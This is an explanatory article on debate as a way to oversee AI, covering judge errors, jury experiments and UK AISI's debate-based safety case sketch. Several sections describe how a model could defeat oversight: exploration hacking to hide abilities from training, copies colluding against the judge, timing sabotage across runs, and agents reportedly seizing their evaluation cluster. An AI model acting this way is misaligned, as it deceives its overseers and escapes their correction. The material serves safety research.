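Repeating a question can expose a judge's random mistakes, but a judge with a mistaken belief makes the same mistake each time. A debater who knows about the belief can steer the argument toward it. The UK AI Security Institute describes such systematic errors as a weak point of debate in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*. In *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*, a 2026 paper cited by Carro and colleagues, Voudouris, Witte and Akata argue that these errors could let dishonest debaters win and that diverse juries might reduce the risk.

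In cross-examination, consistent errors by the judge do much more harm than random ones. Suppose an honest proposer writes 100 correct steps, and a dishonest critic names one for the judge to check. If the judge errs at random on 2% of checks, the critic wins 2% of the time. Now suppose the judge always errs on the same 2% of possible steps, and the critic knows which. The critic then wins whenever the argument contains at least one of those steps. If each step has an independent 2% chance of being one the judge gets wrong, that happens in 87% of arguments.

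If three judges vote in her place, and each always gets 2% of steps wrong, the majority is wrong about a step only when at least two of them are. If their errors are independent, the critic's chance of finding such a step among the 100 drops to 11%. If all three share the same mistaken beliefs, it stays at 87%.

Adding judges can also make matters worse. By a classical result, the Condorcet jury theorem, a majority of independent judges becomes more reliable as the jury grows if each is right more than half the time, and less reliable if each is right less than half the time:

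| Judges | Each right 60% of the time | Each right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 7 | 71% | 29% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

### Votes and discussions

Carro and colleagues tested human juries in two ways. To study voting, they sorted 216 participants who had already judged debates into 72 groups of three, each made up of people who had read the same debate. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. When they gave confident judges more weight, the figures were 45.8% and 65.3%. Both gains were significant.

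Most of the improvement came from the debate. Individual judges were right 58.6% of the time in the pooled results. A majority of three independent judges with that accuracy would be right about 63% of the time, so the vote added roughly what the theorem predicts. The vote added little in the 36 groups where most members had started with the wrong general belief. After the debate, the majority in those groups was right only 41.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% in the other 36.

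In the other test, people read a debate and then discussed it online in small groups for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71 out of 100. Other people instead joined a discussion with two AI models, each arguing for one of the statements. Their accuracy went from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could easily be chance, and their confidence also rose.

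Discussion was riskier among models. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. Copies in the minority tended to give in to the majority, more often when the minority was right. A panel of seven drawn from different models improved from 58% to 64% through discussion, while seven copies of one model fell from 51% to 48%. This fits the argument for diverse juries, but members of the mixed panels also had different invented personalities, so it's unclear from this experiment which kind of diversity helped. The researchers also did not test voting in mixed panels.

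Different models can still make the same mistakes. In *SLMJury* (2026), small models marked answers as right or wrong, and the best of ten three-model juries scored 89.61%, only 0.06 points more than the best single judge. The leading judges shared most of their errors.

The researchers chose the statements for all these juries in advance. Carro and colleagues point out that their results therefore apply to average questions, whereas Voudouris and colleagues consider the worst question a dishonest debater can reach. A jury that judges 98% of steps correctly would do very well in this kind of test, but it could still reach the wrong verdict in 87 of 100 arguments against a critic who knew which steps to pick.

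## A safety case built on debate

Before relying on a model trained by debate, a developer needs to know more than even a judge with no false beliefs could settle. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular use. In 2025, Marie Davidsen Buhl, Jacob Pfau, Benjamin Hilton and Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) sketched one for a system trained by debate. Irving had proposed debate in 2018 with Christiano and Amodei. The safety case is only a sketch because much of the evidence doesn't exist yet. The AISI researchers broke its main claim into smaller ones until a piece of evidence could support each, and they listed "defeaters", possible facts that would make the evidence insufficient.

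Buhl and her co-authors argued that the AI would not do serious harm even if it could. Their central evidence is theory about training rather than tests of the AI's behaviour. Earlier sketches had argued that an AI was unable to do serious harm, or that outside controls would stop it.

### A research agent in an offline datacentre

The example is an AI agent that does AI research inside the company that built it. Developers send a question to a datacentre with no outside connection. The agent works there for about 12 hours, doing what would take a person one or two weeks, and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the datacentre. A second copy of the model advises the developers directly but can't run code. It would need its own, similar safety case.

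Suppose the company asks the agent which of two methods better removes dangerous knowledge from a model. The agent's experiments favour one, but it reports that the other worked better. The developers can't easily tell, because checking the experiments properly could take as long as doing the work themselves. The agent might also hide malicious code in its output or escape from the datacentre, but UK AISI worked out the argument only for false research results.

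The argument makes four claims:

1. The debate game rewards honesty, so debaters who play it nearly optimally are rarely wrong.
2. Training has produced debaters who play it that well.
3. The agent stays honest in use because its training continues.
4. The errors that remain can't add up to a disaster.

"Honest" here means only that the agent's answers are correct.

### Does the game reward honesty?

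Nobody has a set of correct answers for checking the agent's research, so UK AISI compares debate with an imaginary procedure that writes out every possible argument and counter-argument and has a simulated human judge assess every branch. Running this procedure would take far too much computation, and debate is meant to reach the same results with much less. The developer needs a proof that debate does this, and evidence that the full procedure would usually find the truth.

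Obfuscated arguments would invalidate the proof. The researchers planned to avoid them with prover-estimator debate, which was still unpublished. This method gives no answer when small errors could too easily overturn an argument, so they expected such arguments to make the system less useful rather than less safe.

The full procedure could also fail if a word changes its meaning from one branch to another, as "the iceberg" did in the physics debates, because a judge who sees one branch at a time wouldn't notice. Cross-examination guards against this, but prover-estimator debate doesn't. The judges might also share mistaken beliefs. UK AISI suggests measuring their errors in trial debates on subjects with known answers, such as maths, but concedes that people may judge differently where nobody can check their judgements.

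Another risk is that the simulated judge, a model that predicts what people would decide, could deliberately misreport their judgement, perhaps to help the agent. The proposed evidence against this is a set of tests showing that the judge isn't capable of such a scheme. Showing this may be feasible because the judge, unlike the agent, doesn't have to be superhuman.

### Does training reach honest play?

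A developer can see when further training stops raising the reward. But the debaters may have settled on strategies that small changes can't improve, even though a very different strategy would get a much higher reward. UK AISI asks for a proof that good enough debaters of a practical size exist, signs that training has levelled off, and evidence that the debaters haven't missed a much better strategy.

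The evidence that ordinary training can find such debaters is weak. A computer can quickly find the equilibrium of a game small enough to list every strategy in a table, but debate is too large for that. In the DeepMind experiment, the critic had largely stopped improving but still objected to correct solutions, which is a reason not to treat a plateau in training as a sign that it has found such debaters.

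A model could also produce a plateau on purpose. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour that the model tries. In exploration hacking, a model avoids trying something because it expects training to reinforce it. Suppose a critic can spot a kind of flaw that it is trying to hide from people. Pointing out such a flaw would win the debate, and training would make the critic more likely to do so again. If it does this in one debate out of ten, training will soon turn it into a habit. But if the rate is one in a million and training lasts for 100,000 debates, there is about a 90% chance that it never happens. The reward then levels off as it would for an honest critic that had reached its best play.

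UK AISI calls evidence against this an exploration guarantee, and says that nobody yet knows how to get a robust one. The researchers had several early ideas:

- **Freeze the proposer and keep training the critic.** If the proposer's reward then drops sharply, the earlier critic was missing something. If the critic goes on avoiding the same move, though, the reward won't drop.
- **Take the best of many attempts by a weaker model that the developers trust.** This gives a minimum for what the stronger model should achieve. It can't reveal a move that only the stronger model could find.
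- **Examine the model's internal workings.** Some methods might identify extra training data that would change the reward a lot. They are still at an early stage.
- **Build models that exploration hack on purpose.** Researchers could then see which countermeasures work on them, although a model that learned to hide its abilities by itself might behave differently.

This approach is appealing because the developer only has to check whether the model is passing up a large reward, without defining scheming or reading the model's intentions. But the check is useful only if the reward is right. If the judge is easily fooled, more exploration may just help the model find better ways to fool her.

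### Two copies that protect each other

In self-play, the critic and the proposer are copies of the same model, so they might cooperate against the judge. The critic could ignore the proposer's errors. Because the reward is zero-sum, the critic would lose what the proposer gains. But one model plays both roles, so its total reward is the same whether or not the critic points out the errors.

Training works against the pact because it compares different versions of the same turn. If the critic says nothing in seven versions and exposes the error in the eighth, the eighth gets a higher reward and training reinforces it. The pact therefore lasts only if the critic almost never breaks it, and staying silent that consistently is a form of exploration hacking.

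One of the sketch's authors made this connection in the discussion below UK AISI's post. If a critic deliberately overlooks a flaw, another move would have earned it a higher reward, so evidence that no such move remains is also evidence against collusion. The author added that the team had only hinted at ways to get that evidence. The sketch barely covers collusion that includes the judge. The author thought the same remedy might work there in principle, and that a judge model might be too weak to collude.

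Another commenter objected that this moves most of the difficulty into the guarantee. Suppose an AI knows a password that researchers could test but that random guessing would never find. To guarantee that the AI isn't withholding the password, they would need a way to make it reveal anything it knows that they can verify. The commenter thought this was nearly as hard as aligning the AI, though partial solutions for AIs of limited ability seemed very feasible. The commenter also doubted that the reward would ever level off clearly, because debaters would probably keep improving with more training.

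The objection is strong against a guarantee that covers every secret, but a developer might need less than that. If the critic hides a flaw that the weaker trusted model can find in 50 attempts, best-of-50 sampling can expose it. This sampling would still miss flaws that only the strongest model can find, which are the ones people most need its help with.

### Does the agent stay honest in use?

A model that behaves well during training may behave differently afterwards, either because it meets unfamiliar questions or because it was only pretending. UK AISI's answer is to keep training the model while it is in use. Debaters argue over every answer and every action the agent takes, for example about whether an experiment is the right next step. After a fixed number of actions, the developers update the model using the rewards from those debates.

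The evidence here is mostly practical. The developer has to show that updates come often enough, that they reach every copy of the model, and that the agent can't interfere with them. An agent that suddenly turns dishonest can still do damage before the next update.

The final report gets a stricter check. A version of the model trained for this purpose debates the report several times, and the developers use the report only if it passes every time. If each debate passes a false report half the time, ten debates would let through about one false report in a thousand. But a true report that passes each debate 95% of the time would pass all ten only 60% of the time. These figures assume that the debates fail independently, and a false claim that exploits a belief the judge always holds could pass all ten.

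### How many errors are too many?

UK AISI treats each remaining error as if the agent had chosen it to do as much harm as possible. They argue that effective sabotage would require several bad actions, and that the agent's error rate is too low for it to take that many in one run.

For a run of 1,000 actions, the table shows how the risk depends on the number of bad actions that sabotage requires. The last column covers an agent that is wrong 0.1% of the time on average but decides when to be wrong.

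| Bad actions needed | 0.1% of actions wrong, at random | 1% wrong, at random | 0.1% wrong on average, timed by the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% of runs | Almost all | Up to all |
| 5 | 0.4% | 97% | Up to 20% |
| 20 | Almost none | 0.3% | Up to 5% |

A limit on the average error rate therefore gives much less protection against an agent that concentrates its errors in a few runs. It could behave perfectly in four runs out of five and take five bad actions in the fifth. The researchers reset the datacentre between runs so that the agent can't spread one act of sabotage over several runs. But copies of one model could still concentrate their errors without communicating, by each choosing at random whether to sabotage its run.

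It is also hard to establish how many bad actions an attack would require. UK AISI would rely on experts to work through the possible attacks, and notes that continued training may make the agent more capable, so that it needs fewer steps. An agent might also mislead its readers with true statements that each pass a debate. Holland and colleagues later proved that a debater can do something similar under the doubly-efficient rules.

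The argument holds only if all four claims do. UK AISI says a real safety case should give each claim a probability. If each were 90% likely and they were independent, the whole argument would have a 66% chance of holding. The researchers suggest combining this argument with others, such as tests of how the model behaves when it appears to have a chance to misbehave. If a second, independent argument were equally strong, the chance of both failing would be about 12%.

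### One catastrophic action

The last two claims depend on a low-stakes setting, which Christiano defined in 2021 as one where a few decisions can do only a little damage. If each decision can do at most *h* harm and the agent makes *k* decisions between updates, it can do at most *h* × *k* harm before the next update. The setting is low-stakes if this is small compared with everything at risk.

If debate lets through a fraction ε of errors, the total harm over *T* decisions, compared with an aligned system, grows no faster than

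*hk*√*T* + *hεT*

up to a constant factor. The first part is the cost of learning from mistakes that the judge recognises. Per decision, it shrinks as the agent gains experience. With 100 decisions between updates and the constant ignored, it is 0.1*h* per decision after a million decisions and 0.01*h* after a hundred million. The second part comes from mistakes that the judge doesn't recognise, and it stays at *hε* per decision however long training continues.

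If a single decision could cause a catastrophe, *h* is as large as everything at risk and the formula gives no useful limit. An agent that makes one mistake in 10,000 actions would still make at least one in about 10% of runs. Retraining the agent afterwards wouldn't undo the harm. The argument therefore doesn't cover, for example, an AI that controls weapons or one that can copy itself to outside computers in one step.

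UK AISI expected that the most dangerous superhuman systems would not be in low-stakes settings. The researchers hoped that an earlier, weaker system could safely do research on how to align those later ones. They also suggested holding debates about possible actions before the agent takes any of them, so that training could correct it before it does harm, though some errors would still get through. They also hoped that people's worst errors of judgement are mostly about unimportant things, but said only that this seemed plausible.

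In the discussion of UK AISI's post, an author agreed that the low-stakes claim was the weakest part of the sketch. The agent might persuade someone to change the arrangements, or tamper with its own training inside the datacentre. This worry became more concrete in 2026, when, according to 80,000 Hours, AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computer cluster running their evaluation. Cutting off outside connections, as the sketch requires, wouldn't by itself prevent an agent from taking over the computers it runs on.

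### From a sketch to research problems

Commenters on the 2025 post were mostly interested but doubtful. One thought the approach would probably work on AIs capable enough to do useful research, and praised the authors for admitting that it wouldn't handle full superintelligence. Another expected two superhuman debaters to compete to manipulate the judge. An author replied that recursive debate makes this less likely, because a debater can lose over a single inconsistency and can't hide it among many claims. But the author was unsure that honesty would win.

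A longer exchange concerned questions unlike any the judges have considered. Irving replied that a method might have to report uncertainty on such questions, and that debate wouldn't be competitive if people needed answers to too many of them. The discussion then compared this with physics, where people who knew only Newton's theory could still recognise that a question involved speeds at which nobody had tested the theory. Debaters might likewise convince a judge that a question lies outside what her theories cover, even if she can't follow the better theory. She would avoid a wrong answer, but she couldn't use what the AI knows, which would be a serious handicap against rivals who could.

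UK AISI has used the sketch mainly to divide up research. *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, a talk from its alignment team, describes turning each assumption into a precise theoretical statement or a clean test, so that many people can work on them at once. The theory has advanced furthest, through a proof for prover-estimator debate that was published and later corrected. The sketch also called for rules that training could realistically learn and that didn't require stable arguments. Li and colleagues' rules help with learning because they make honesty a dominant strategy, but their limit on rules that treat human judgement as a black box makes it look harder to avoid requiring stable arguments.

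No comparable progress is visible on exploration guarantees. The DeepMind proposer did unlearn its instruction to give wrong answers, but it hadn't been avoiding rewarded behaviour to protect itself from training.

In 2025, UK AISI noted that Google DeepMind had committed to writing safety cases for future systems that cross certain capability thresholds, and that Anthropic and OpenAI had committed to similar documents. These commitments don't mean that the developers rely on debate. UK AISI described its own safety case sketch as the first detailed one to argue that a system is aligned. If so, no developer had by then published a detailed alignment case built on debate. DeepMind did not claim that its 2026 training experiment showed a product was safe.

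### Irving and Christiano in 2026

Irving has since left the institute and is now chief scientist at Resolution. In August 2026 he debated scalable oversight with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of optimism about AI alignment. Yudkowsky said that neither current human institutions nor anything close to them could align superintelligent AI. Irving signalled strong disagreement, according to *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026). But in 2025 he and his co-authors had written that they weren't confident anyone could fill the gaps in their safety case.

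Christiano, who now heads the Alignment Research Center, is more pessimistic. Before giving the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he said that RLHF "will probably break down at some point" and that it was unclear which alternative would work, according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*. In the first lecture, he said that nobody had yet shown that using weaker models to oversee stronger ones works, according to the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI*. That remark is about weaker overseers in general, which includes a weaker model judging a debate.

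When developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping, according to 80,000 Hours' summary of the lectures. Debate penalises a proposer for errors that the critic finds, so the proposer could learn to make errors that the critic can't find.

In the interview *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) summarises Christiano as giving no single current approach better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. Christiano describes a hope that AIs will work out a solution themselves while AI research is rapidly accelerating. People would then need a way to tell whether the AIs' alignment research was sound, and Irving and his co-authors chose this use for their safety case.
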